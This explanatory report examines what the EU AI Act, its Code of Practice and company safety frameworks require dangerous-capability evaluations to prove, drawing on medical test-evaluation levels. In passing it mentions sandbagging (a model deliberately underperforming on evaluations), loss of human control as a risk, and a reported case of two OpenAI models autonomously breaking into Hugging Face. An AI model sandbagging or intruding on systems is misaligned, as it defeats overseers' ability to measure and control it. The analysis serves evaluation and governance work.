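# What frontier AI rules and company safety frameworks require evaluations to show

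## What are the levels of evidence for a test, and how do they apply to AI?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and their developers test them for dangerous abilities as well as useful ones. These structured tests, usually called evaluations, examine what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what people can make it do. Developers most often test whether a model can help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, or automate AI research. Since 2023, a growing number of companies have published policies that tie the release and protection of a model to the results. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, says in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that those policies then served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

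The EU AI Act's legal duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025. They are heavier for models that carry "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The European Commission presents the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a way for providers to demonstrate that they meet their obligations under the Act. Under the Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that does not sign the Code must demonstrate compliance by other means. The Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), amendments in March 2026 brought New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely into line with SB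 53. The law firm Davis Polk gives January 1, 2027 as the RAISE Act's effective date.

The rest is company policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, dated April 2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) each describe dangerous levels of ability and how the company plans to respond to them. Each company can rewrite its own document, and Anthropic, which calls its policy voluntary, has issued nine versions in under three years. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests frontier models, counted twelve such policies, including those of Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Policy and law overlap somewhat, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. OpenAI (2026) has responded with a separate Frontier Governance Framework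 that covers its legal duties and keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

All of these documents rely on test results, but few specify what a result has to prove. Medical researchers have debated the same question since the 1970s.

### Six levels of evidence

In the early 1970s, American hospitals began using computed tomography, an X-ray technique that produces cross-sections of the body, and a debate began over how to judge it. A scan can help a patient only through what a doctor concludes from it and then does. *Proposals for a Phased Evaluation of Medical Tests* (Lijmer, Leeflang and Bossuyt, 2009) traces most later schemes for evaluating medical tests back to a committee that the American College of Radiology set up in 1972 under Lee Lusted. The committee distinguished between a scan's effects on the diagnosis, on the treatment plan and on the patient. By 1978, the US Office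 of Technology Assessment was using a five-level list in *Assessing the Efficacy and Safety of Medical Technologies*.

*The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (Fryback and Thornbury, 1991) sets out one of the best-known versions, which has six levels. It applies to AI fairly easily. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer asks the model a few hundred questions about laboratory work, experts grade the answers, and the developer compares the score with a pass mark. If the score is too high, the developer can add safeguards, which are measures that keep people from using a capability for harm, such as refusals, filters, monitoring or access limits.

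| Level | For a medical scan | For the bioweapons test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical | The machine produces clear, reproducible images | The test runs properly, and a second run or a second grader gives nearly the same score |
| 2. Accuracy | Readings separate patients who have the disease from patients who do not | Scores separate models that can help a novice from models that cannot |
| 3. Belief ("diagnostic thinking" in the original) | The doctor revises the probability of disease | The people who decide on release revise their estimate of the risk |
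| 4. Decision (effect on patient management) | The treatment plan changes | The developer holds back the model, adds safeguards or tightens security |
| 5. Outcome | Patients live longer or better | Attacks become less likely or less deadly |
| 6. Societal | The benefits to society exceed the costs | The gain in safety exceeds the cost of testing, delay and lost legitimate use |

Fryback and Thornbury's central claim is that success at each lower level is logically necessary, but not sufficient, for success at the levels above it. For example, nobody can read a badly blurred image accurately. If the reading is no better than chance, the doctor has no reason to revise the diagnosis, and therefore no reason to change the treatment. If the treatment doesn't change, the patient's recovery won't either.

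An accurate test may still not help the patient, and this causes more trouble in practice. A scan may only confirm what the doctor already believed, or it may reveal a disease that has no treatment. In a large British trial, screening for ovarian cancer found more cancers early but did not reduce deaths from the disease.

Published evidence tends to be at the lower levels. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 100 AI products sold in Europe for interpreting scans and found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of them. The other 36 had 237 papers between them. About 65% of those papers measured the software's stand-alone accuracy, and only 18 products had any evidence at level 3 or above. Regulators do not necessarily require more. The trials behind US clearance of diagnostic tests mostly produce data on levels 1 and 2, according to the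 review *Beyond Accuracy*.

Lijmer and colleagues compared 19 schemes of this kind and rejected the idea that researchers must work through the levels one at a time. In their view, accuracy studies are neither sufficient nor always necessary for showing that a test helps patients. This is compatible with Fryback and Thornbury's scale, which ranks what a test has achieved and does not set the order of studies. A test cannot help anyone through its results unless it can tell the sick from the healthy, but a randomised trial can show that tested patients live longer without a separate study of accuracy. Lijmer and colleagues add that Fryback and Thornbury never proposed a fixed order, though later readers often thought they had.

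According to the same review, evidence of accuracy can be enough by itself when the target condition is well defined and finding it leads to an effective response. If doctors already know that a drug clears an infection, a better test for that infection may not need a new trial to show that patients benefit. Van Leeuwen and colleagues make a similar allowance for software that takes a measurement a radiologist would otherwise take. This standard is demanding when applied to AI. Evidence of accuracy could be enough by itself if the dangerous capability were well defined and developers reliably responded to a positive result with safeguards that work.

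### The bioweapons test, level by level

The technical level is the easiest to reach. Language models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so the developer has to run the test several times, check that graders agree, and make sure that no broken tool or garbled question has lowered the score. These checks don't show whether the questions have anything to do with weapons.

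Accuracy is harder to establish because it has to be measured against a reference standard, the best available way of establishing the truth. In medicine, this could be a biopsy for a suspicious shadow on a scan. The equivalent here would be to give novices the model and see whether they end up with a weapon, which no developer can do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, uses the same example. Testers cannot observe whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with an AI's help, but they can check whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen. This test is a proxy, something testers measure because they cannot measure the thing of interest directly. Lijmer and colleagues count a missing reference standard as a problem for accuracy-centred schemes even in medicine, where researchers can sometimes construct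 a substitute.

The direct way to measure a change in belief is to record what the doctor thinks, run the test, and ask again. A University of Michigan group that included Fryback and Thornbury tried this in 1972 and 1973 with X-ray examinations of the urinary tract. The group also intended to measure the effect on treatment, but clinicians balked at writing a treatment plan for a patient who had not yet had the examination, and the College of Radiology's committee put off all further attempts to measure effects on thinking. An AI developer could measure a change in belief more easily, by having the people who decide on release write down their estimate of the risk before they see the scores. Without such a record, outsiders have little way of knowing whether the scores informed the decision. Even a clear change of mind has limited value as evidence, because doctors and executives can confidently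 revise a judgment and be wrong.

Evidence at the decision level always compares what happened with what would have happened without the test result. If a company was going to filter questions about pathogens whatever the score, the test did not change that decision. Unlike a doctor ordering a scan, a frontier developer typically made what it is testing. It also decides on release, so the same organisation supplies the evidence and bears the burden of acting on it.

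Ordinary outcome evidence is almost impossible to get for this example, because biological attacks are so rare that a year without one is almost no evidence about the tests. Medicine has a partial answer to such problems. Lijmer and colleagues mention decision analysis as an alternative to trials. They also describe how the US Preventive Services Task Force, which makes recommendations on screening, maps the causal steps from screening to health and judges the evidence for them as a whole. The AI version would combine evidence that the test is accurate, that alarms lead to safeguards, and that the safeguards hold up against people trying to get around them. Weak evidence for any of these would weaken the conclusion.

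The societal level includes the effects on everyone else. Filters that block a would-be attacker may also block a vaccine researcher, and delaying a release also delays its benefits.

### Claims about the model and claims about the test

Applying Van Leeuwen and colleagues' review directly to frontier AI can be misleading. In radiology, the AI software is the test and a person is the patient, so comparing radiologists with and without the software is a study of the test. In a dangerous capability evaluation, the evaluation is the test and the AI model is the patient. Comparing novices with and without a chatbot is therefore a study of the model, and it does not show whether anyone will act on the result.

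Claims about the model progress from a score to a capability, then to uplift, and finally to the probability of harm, while claims about the test follow Fryback and Thornbury's levels. A developer might prove that a model gives novices a great deal of help but still release it without safeguards, in which case the evidence about the model would be excellent but the test would have protected nobody. A test could also delay every release in the industry even if its scores had nothing to do with weapons.

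People can therefore read too much into an evaluation in two ways. They can mistake capability for harm, concluding that an attack is now likely because the model answered expert questions. They can also mistake testing for protection and assume the public is safer because the developer ran the evaluations. Both mistakes are easy to make when calling a model "dangerous" or "tested".

Each step from a test score to a conclusion about harm needs an assumption that the score alone does not establish. The first is that the score reflects the model's capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows a definition from philosophy, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at a task if it "tried". Testers observe only performance, which may fall short of that. A tester who words the questions badly, withholds tools that real users have, or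 accepts a refusal at face value will measure less than the model can do. Bringing out a model's full ability during a test is called elicitation. Anthropic's public log of changes to its policy (2026) includes an admission from October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers and taking the best of several attempts. The company judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low. METR found commitments on elicitation in seven of the twelve company policies. Scores can also overstate how much a model would help in practice, since a model that has memorised the textbook may be of little use to someone whose experiment keeps failing.

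Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have. A capable model gives little uplift if a search engine would have done as well, or if a novice cannot carry out its advice. Testers can measure uplift in a trial that gives some participants the model and others only ordinary resources. The result depends on which resources count as ordinary. OpenAI's policy, as METR reproduces it, compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's September 2025 wording compares it with a world without generative AI. Fixed baselines like these capture uplift that accumulates across models. If each developer instead compared its new model with the chatbots already on sale, every model might add only a little, while the total help available to an attacker could grow a lot.

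Companies set their capability thresholds at different points along this line. A capability threshold describes a level of dangerous ability at which a rule or framework calls for stronger protection. Anthropic sets one at models that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI's corresponding threshold is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. Both concern uplift. Google DeepMind's September 2025 threshold is further along, at additional expected harm at severe scale. The question-and-answer test from the running example yields only a score, so in all three cases the developer has to argue from that score to uplift or harm before it can decide whether the model has reached the threshold.

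Whether uplift leads to harm depends on the attacker's motives, access to materials, the chance that the police intervene, and the safeguards. At the novice threshold, Anthropic recommends that any frontier developer make a "strong argument" that individual users and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. This is a claim about residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. A high quiz score does not refute the claim, and no quiz score can establish it once a model is past the threshold.

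A model without the relevant capability gives no uplift, so its advice does not make harm more likely. A trustworthy low score therefore supports a much stronger conclusion than a high score does. Such a score is difficult to get, because it requires full elicitation on questions that an attacker's helper would need to answer.

### Four ways to count a test's mistakes

Medical researchers describe a test's accuracy with a two-by-two table, and the same table works for AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 models take the bioweapons test and we know for certain that 10 of them can help a novice.

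| | Model can help a novice | Model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Test raises the alarm | 8 | 9 |
| Test raises no alarm | 2 | 81 |

Sensitivity is the share of capable models that the test catches, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless models that the test correctly clears, here 81 of 90, or 90%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 8 of 17, or about 47%. Machine-learning researchers call sensitivity "recall", and doctors call precision "positive predictive value". *Clinical utility of genomic sequencing* also uses these equivalences when it applies Fryback and Thornbury's scale to genetic tests. Precision depends on how common the capability is among the models tested, so it can change from one year's models to the next even if the test stays the same.

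The percentage of correct verdicts is a poor guide to how good a test is. The test in the example gets 89% right, but a test that never flagged any model would get 90% right and miss every dangerous one.

The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. A false alarm may mean needless safeguards and a delayed product. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) warns that an evaluation which misses a dangerous capability at a critical level can lead to decisions with significant risks. A developer can make one mistake less common by moving the pass mark, but the other then becomes more common. A lower mark might catch all 10 capable models but raise false alarms over 30 harmless ones instead of 9. Safety buffers also accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer dangerous models. As the Google DeepMind paper describes them, developers set the alarm to go off while a model is still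 some distance short of the threshold, measured in computing power or months. A buffer also covers the time between rounds of testing, since developers cannot test constantly.

### Reading a clause

For every clause in these laws and policies, readers can ask what evidence it requires and what conclusion it allows. Both can be placed on the medical scale and on the line from score to harm. If the conclusion is higher than the evidence, it also depends on an assumption, and readers can ask who has defended that assumption and how well.

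Under Amazon's policy, as excerpted by METR, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards" when evaluations demonstrate that a model has crossed one of Amazon's thresholds. This requires evidence at the accuracy level, because only a test that separates capable models from incapable ones can demonstrate a crossing, but the sentence sets no error rate and names no reference standard. It also implies that a model with no demonstrated crossing needs no added safeguards, which Amazon can rely on only if the test has high sensitivity. Amazon's promise to act on test results is not evidence that those results have ever changed what it did. The sentence also doesn't require evidence at the outcome level, about whether "appropriate" safeguards would reduce harm.

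## What do the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice require an evaluation to show?

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and, in a separate clause, to assess and mitigate their risks. It doesn't specify how good an evaluation has to be before a developer can use it to conclude that a risk is under control. The Code of Practice is much more detailed. Developers who sign it have to estimate the probability of harm and stop if they judge the risk unacceptable. But its rules on scientific quality cover only the evaluations, and developers have a lot of freedom in how they judge risk from the results.

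### Which models carry systemic risk

Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk partly by what models can do and partly by what could happen as a result. The definition appears in *Article 55*, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's online copy of one of the Act's main provisions on general-purpose models. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models and have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the value chain, roughly the businesses that build on a model and their customers.

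Under Article 51(1)(a), a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities "evaluated on the basis of appropriate technical tools and methodologies" (activeMind.legal, *Article 51*). The clause mentions indicators and benchmarks but does not name any. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The European Commission (2025) has since published studies by outside scientists on how to identify high-impact capabilities and what safety benchmarks can contribute. It expects these studies to inform its work under the Act.

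In practice, the Act classifies models mainly by the size of the training run. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it. A developer can count these single steps of arithmetic without testing the model, so training compute serves as a proxy for capability. The Commission's guidelines let a provider, the Act's term for a company that puts a model on the EU market, contest the presumption. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the provider has to demonstrate from the model's capabilities that the model presents no systemic risk. Because the provider has to show that a risk is absent, it needs a test that rarely misses a dangerous capability.

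The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned about the compute rule in a statement that accompanies the chapter's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, because the Act's definition concerns capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. But they cited estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. If so, the rule should still flag the frontier models (high sensitivity), but a growing share of the models it flags will not be frontier models (falling precision). Their recommendations included updating the threshold, giving providers a fast way to contest the presumption, and exploring thresholds based on capabilities.

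### Two duties and no standard of proof

Article 55(1) gives providers of these models four duties. Under point (a), they must evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Under point (b), they must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", along with their sources. The other two duties concern incident reports and cybersecurity.

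Suppose a provider gives its model the bioweapons test, follows the best available protocol and documents the result. That largely meets point (a). The provider then decides, under point (b), that the biological risk is under control. Article 55 doesn't require the provider to base this decision on the test, and it sets no pass mark, error rate or level of confidence for a provider that does. The closest link between the test and the decision is a phrase in point (a), which requires adversarial testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks". The phrase gives the purpose of the testing but doesn't specify how well the testing must serve it.

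The "state of the art" standard only compares a provider's methods with the best ones available. A provider could therefore meet it with a test that misses half of all dangerous models, if no better test exists.

This drafting can reasonably be defended, because tests of frontier models go out of date quickly and an error rate written into the Act could have been obsolete before the duties applied. A court could also read "assess" as requiring sound evidence. Article 55(2) leaves the detail to other documents. Providers can rely on a code of practice until there is a harmonised standard, a European technical standard that the Commission has requested. Complying with a harmonised standard gives a provider a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities assume it has met the duties the standard covers.

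Annex XI lists the documents that providers must keep but doesn't set a standard of proof, so a provider that honestly describes a poor test has met the requirement. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI*, providers of systemic-risk models must describe their evaluation strategies in detail, including the results, criteria, metrics and "the methodology on the identification of limitations". This last item could refer to limitations of the model or of the evaluation. If it refers to the evaluation, providers have to explain how they look for weaknesses in their tests, which bears on accuracy. Otherwise the documents mostly contain evidence at the technical level, since they let a reader check how the provider ran its tests.

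### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, a year after they began to apply. 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) lists its powers: demanding documents and information (Article 91), evaluating a model and obtaining access to it (Article 92), ordering corrective measures (Article 93) and imposing fines (Article 101). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Companies have until August 2, 2027 to bring models they released before August 2, 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

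Article 92 matters most for the quality of evidence because the Commission can now run its own tests and no longer has to rely on a provider's results alone. But its testers have no better reference standard than the provider has, and there are few of them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July. The chairs who led work on the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI safety unit of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

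The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler adds that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and evaluation.

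The Commission's public statements have also become firmer. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had autonomously broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On September 11, when a journalist asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that the Act was "fully enforced" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

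The EU has also amended the Act, but without changing these duties. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026. It postponed the obligations for high-risk AI systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In the chapter on general-purpose models, it replaced only Article 56(6), which concerns how the Commission assesses codes of practice. The full text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, leaves the definition of systemic risk, the compute presumption, Article 55 and Annex XI unchanged. The law also gives the AI Office new powers to inspect and investigate, but these concern AI systems, the products that companies build on models.

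The Code's standing has changed because the Commission can no longer approve a code through an implementing act, a type of binding EU measure. According to the law's preamble, approval isn't strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A company that follows the Code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but the authorities don't have to assume that the company has complied.

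### What makes an evaluation good enough under the Code

The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it promise to complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, and to run lighter evaluations at intervals along the way. The lighter evaluations help identify models that need more careful testing, but they "need not adhere to Appendix 3", which contains the Code's quality standard. If they miss a risk, the full assessment must still take place before release, though the company may already be using the model internally by then.

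For the full assessment, Measure 3.2 requires evaluations of the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Propensities are what a model tends to do, and affordances are what its setup makes possible, such as access to tools. Some testing must be open-ended so that testers can find abilities they had not thought to look for. The measure's examples of suitable methods include question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations and human uplift studies.

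The Code of Practice doesn't rank evaluation methods, although an uplift study gives evidence much closer to harm than a question set, which yields only a score. A company can choose either if it is "appropriate", which the Code's glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The company makes the first choice, but the AI Office could object that a question set is too weak for a particular risk.

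Appendix 3.1 requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts. The table defines each part using the glossary in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter and adds the level of evidence each part reaches.

| Requirement | What it means | Some ways to show it | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | The same data, methods and conditions give consistent results, so others can check them | An independent group repeats the evaluation, or the company gives the AI Office its data and code | Technical |
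| Internal validity | Results are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" and free of methodological flaws that could undermine them | Large samples, repeated runs, statistical tests, keeping test questions out of the training data | Technical, and part of what accuracy requires |
| External validity | Results can serve as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment" | Documenting the test environment, how varied it is, and how it differs from real conditions | Accuracy, but only about the model's behaviour |

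Internal validity is narrower than accuracy in the medical sense because it applies only "in the evaluation setting." A bioweapons quiz has internal validity if its score correctly reflects how well the model answers the questions, even if those questions have little to do with weapons.

External validity concerns how a model behaves outside the test. If the quiz had it, a model with a high score would also give good advice when a real user described a failed experiment, and a model with a low score would not. The definition doesn't cover whether the user then succeeds or whether anyone suffers harm, so an evaluation can meet the Code's highest quality standard without providing any evidence about uplift.

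The evidence for external validity can also be weak. The glossary allows the kind of evidence to vary by risk, but its examples are all forms of documentation. A company could document that its quiz, unlike a real attack, requires no practical skills, without measuring how often the quiz gives the wrong result. The chapter sets no maximum rate for missed dangers or false alarms.

No reference standard exists, so the Code's drafters couldn't have required a comparison with one. But a company could partly check the quiz by running both it and an uplift study on several models, then seeing whether the quiz scores predict how much the models help people. The Code allows this kind of validation but doesn't require it.

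The elicitation rules in Appendix 3.2 do more to make results accurate. Companies must minimise the risk of under-elicitation, where testers fail to draw out a model's full abilities, and of sandbagging, where the model deliberately performs below them. At a minimum, they must match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in their own risk scenarios and give the model the kind of tools it will have in use. If a scenario involves a skilled group that would train the model further on biological data, the testers must try that too. These rules make a low score more trustworthy, but how much they require depends on which attackers the company considers. A company that considers only lone amateurs can argue that amateur-level elicitation meets the minimum.

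Under Appendix 3.4, testers should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower the scores. The appendix gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum testing time for most risks and methods. Appendix 3.5 also requires testing by qualified independent evaluators, which partly addresses the concern about developers testing their own products. A company can go without them if it searches early and finds nobody suitable, but it must then count their absence as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

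According to a recital at the start of the chapter, signatories often have to use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can show that systemic risk is "conclusively ruled out". That quoted phrase may be the chapter's most demanding one about proof, but the chapter never requires a state-of-the-art method to be conclusive.

### From a capability to a probability of harm

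Measure 3.3 requires companies to model each systemic risk, which means working out the paths by which it could lead to harm. For biological weapons, one path might be that a person who wants to cause an outbreak gets advice from the model, obtains materials, produces a pathogen and releases it. The US Preventive Services Task Force similarly maps the steps from screening to health.

The Task Force then judges the evidence for those steps. Measure 3.3 requires companies to use state-of-the-art modelling methods, start from their risk scenarios and take into account what they have already learned, but it sets no standard for the evidence behind each step. Appendix 3 sets a standard of rigour only for model evaluations. The Code is therefore most exact about the part of the argument that companies can study in a laboratory. How easily an amateur can buy materials, or how many people would want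 to, is at least as important to the conclusion but gets much less scrutiny.

Companies must next estimate "the probability and severity of harm" under Measure 3.4. This extends the assessment well beyond accuracy to harm itself. It also involves the belief level, because the company has to record what it thinks about the risk once it has the test results.

The estimate can be entirely qualitative. The measure's examples include a score such as "moderate" or "critical" and a matrix entry that combines "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". A company doesn't have to define these words with numbers.

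This can hide large disagreements. If two companies assess an attack that would cause €100 billion of damage, both might call it "unlikely", even though one means a 10% chance over the next year and the other means 0.1%. Their written estimates would look identical, but their expected damages would be €10 billion and €100 million. It would also be hard to check either company's track record later, since "unlikely" is compatible with the attack either happening or not.

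There is no long record of AI-assisted biological attacks from which to calculate a frequency, so a precise figure would suggest more knowledge than the company has. This is a good reason to prefer a qualitative estimate to a single number, but a weaker reason to prefer one to a range, which Measure 3.4 also allows. By giving a range of 0.1% to 10%, for example, the company would show how little it knows and still give the AI Office something to question.

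### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk under Measure 4.1. The Code singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each of these, the company has to define tiers "in terms of model capabilities", which work like the capability thresholds in company policies. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. Companies may also build propensities or risk estimates into the tiers. For other risks, they can use a different kind of criterion if tiers are unsuitable.

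Tiers describe what a model can do, so to reach a verdict about harm, the company must justify how its use of them "ensures" that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The Code doesn't specify what evidence would support such a strong claim or how much risk is acceptable. The company must also consider its estimate of probability and severity, but it can decide how much weight to give that estimate. It could find that the model falls below a tier, note that the estimated risk is "moderate", and conclude that the risk is acceptable. That conclusion about harm would depend mainly on evidence at the accuracy level and on the company's argument for where it drew the line.

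The company has to add a safety margin that is "appropriate" for the risk and allows for three kinds of uncertainty: the model may become more capable after the assessment, the assessment may have been wrong, and the safeguards may fail. As an example of the second kind, the Code mentions the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which is the closest the chapter comes to requiring an error rate.

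A track record of this kind could help a company decide how much margin to leave. Suppose a company sets its tier at a score of 60% on the bioweapons test, and later work with better elicitation has shown that its past tests underestimated models by up to 10 points. It could then treat a score of 50% as an alarm. A company that has never rechecked its earlier tests would have to guess the margin, and the Code doesn't set a minimum.

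The decision rule in Measure 4.2 is strict as written. A company may continue developing a model, use it internally or release it only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or the company can reasonably foresee that they soon will be, it must add safeguards or tighten security before proceeding, and if necessary restrict the model, withhold it from the market or recall it. It must then repeat the assessment.

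This is a requirement at the decision level. It goes further than Amazon's promise to apply appropriate safeguards because stopping is explicitly one of the options. Like that promise, it isn't evidence that test results have changed what any company did. The company also judges the risk by criteria it wrote itself.

Two other provisions could produce some of the missing evidence. Measure 1.1 requires companies to forecast when they will have a model above the highest tier their models have already reached, and to explain their assumptions. The AI Office receives these forecasts unredacted. If a company forecasts that it will reach a tier in 2028 and its own tests place a model there in 2027, the AI Office has a record of what the company expected before the result. This helps at the belief level, although it concerns capability rather than harm. Measure 7.2 requires the company to describe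 how it decided to proceed, and whether and how independent evaluators' input influenced the decision. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't establish what the company would have done without the evaluators.

The Code endorses the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess. On that basis, companies should consider trends in AI adoption and research when they identify risks. But the Code doesn't instruct them to treat a risk as unacceptable when the evidence is poor. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they account for uncertainty mainly through the safety margin.

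### What a company has to write down

Before a company puts a model on the market, it must prepare a Model Report for the AI Office. Measure 7.2 requires the report to include "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". This makes the report similar to a safety case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

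The second requirement in Measure 7.2 may be the most useful: the company has to state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. Even a company that gave its risk estimate in a single word therefore has to make a claim that could later turn out to be false. For example, a company that argues the biological risk is acceptable because its model can't plan an experiment with many steps would have to acknowledge that new tools or more computing time could change this. Measure 7.6 requires the company to update its report if one of the stated conditions comes about or if new findings seriously undermine the external validity of the evaluations. Incidents involving the model can also require an update.

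Measure 7.3 requires the company to provide the evidence behind its justification. This includes its risk estimates with reasons, the results of its risk modelling, and all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks. The company must explain how it scored the evaluations, how it elicited the model's abilities and, where possible, how the model compares with people. It must also compare the residual risk, which is the risk with safeguards in place, to the risk from the fully elicited model. The difference is the company's estimate of how much its safeguards reduce the risk.

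The AI Office also gets at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and it can ask for more. Five samples will usually reveal a widespread problem but can miss a less common one. If a broken tool had spoiled half of the test runs, five random runs would include a spoiled one about 97% of the time, compared with about 41% if it had spoiled one run in ten. The company could then report a misleadingly low score without the AI Office noticing.

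Companies must submit the report to the AI Office by the time they put the model on the market, but the office doesn't have to approve it before release. A company that the office considers to be acting in good faith can send the full version up to 15 business days late if it first provides an interim report with the justification. The public may see much less than the office does, because Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

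### When benchmark scores lighten the duties

Companies can avoid some of this work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. They don't have to use independent evaluators before release, give such evaluators free access afterwards, or publish a summary of the Model Report. If the model qualifies for every risk they have identified, they can also skip the six-monthly updates they otherwise send the AI Office on their most capable models. They must still evaluate the model themselves and justify the comparison in the Model Report.

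Appendix 2.2 sets three conditions for each risk:

1. After identifying the systemic risks, the company doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise than with the reference model.
2. On light-weight benchmarks, the model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The benchmarks must measure both general capabilities and those specific to the risk, and they must be at least state of the art. The company can disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
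3. The company knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and it has no other reasonable grounds to believe that there is one.

The company must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and for gaps in what it knows about the reference model.

The second condition treats benchmark scores as evidence of the models' relative risk, so the benchmarks must be able to detect fairly small differences. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, the reference model's true success rate is 60%, and the new model's is 65%. If their results vary independently, the new model will score no higher than the reference model roughly one time in six by chance. A benchmark that is too easy is even less informative, because two models that both score 99% can differ a great deal on harder problems. Requiring state-of-the-art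 benchmarks should rule out the worst cases, but requiring "light-weight" ones favors smaller benchmarks, which detect small differences less reliably.

The reference model must also meet the conditions in Appendix 2.1. The company must know enough about it and have no reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. The model must also have either completed the Code's full assessment or been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. An older model can therefore count as safe without being assessed under the Code. The most capable models of late 2026 are unlikely to qualify by comparison with models that old, but newer models can become references once they have completed the full assessment. A company could then compare each model with its predecessor and disregard a minor increase every time, and the conditions don't expressly limit the total increase.

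This provision is more reasonable for some models than for others. If a company releases a smaller version of a model that outside evaluators have already tested, with the same training data and safeguards, then low benchmark scores and the absence of known differences are good evidence that the risk is no greater. If the company trained the new model by a different method, the argument depends much more on the scores. The other two conditions also become weaker, because they depend on what the company knows and foresees, and it will know less about a new kind of model.

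### Testing whether the safeguards work

Most of Appendix 3 concerns what a model can do, but Appendix 3.3 covers whether safeguards stop people from using it for harm. In the medical comparison, evidence about safeguards is evidence about the treatment rather than the test.

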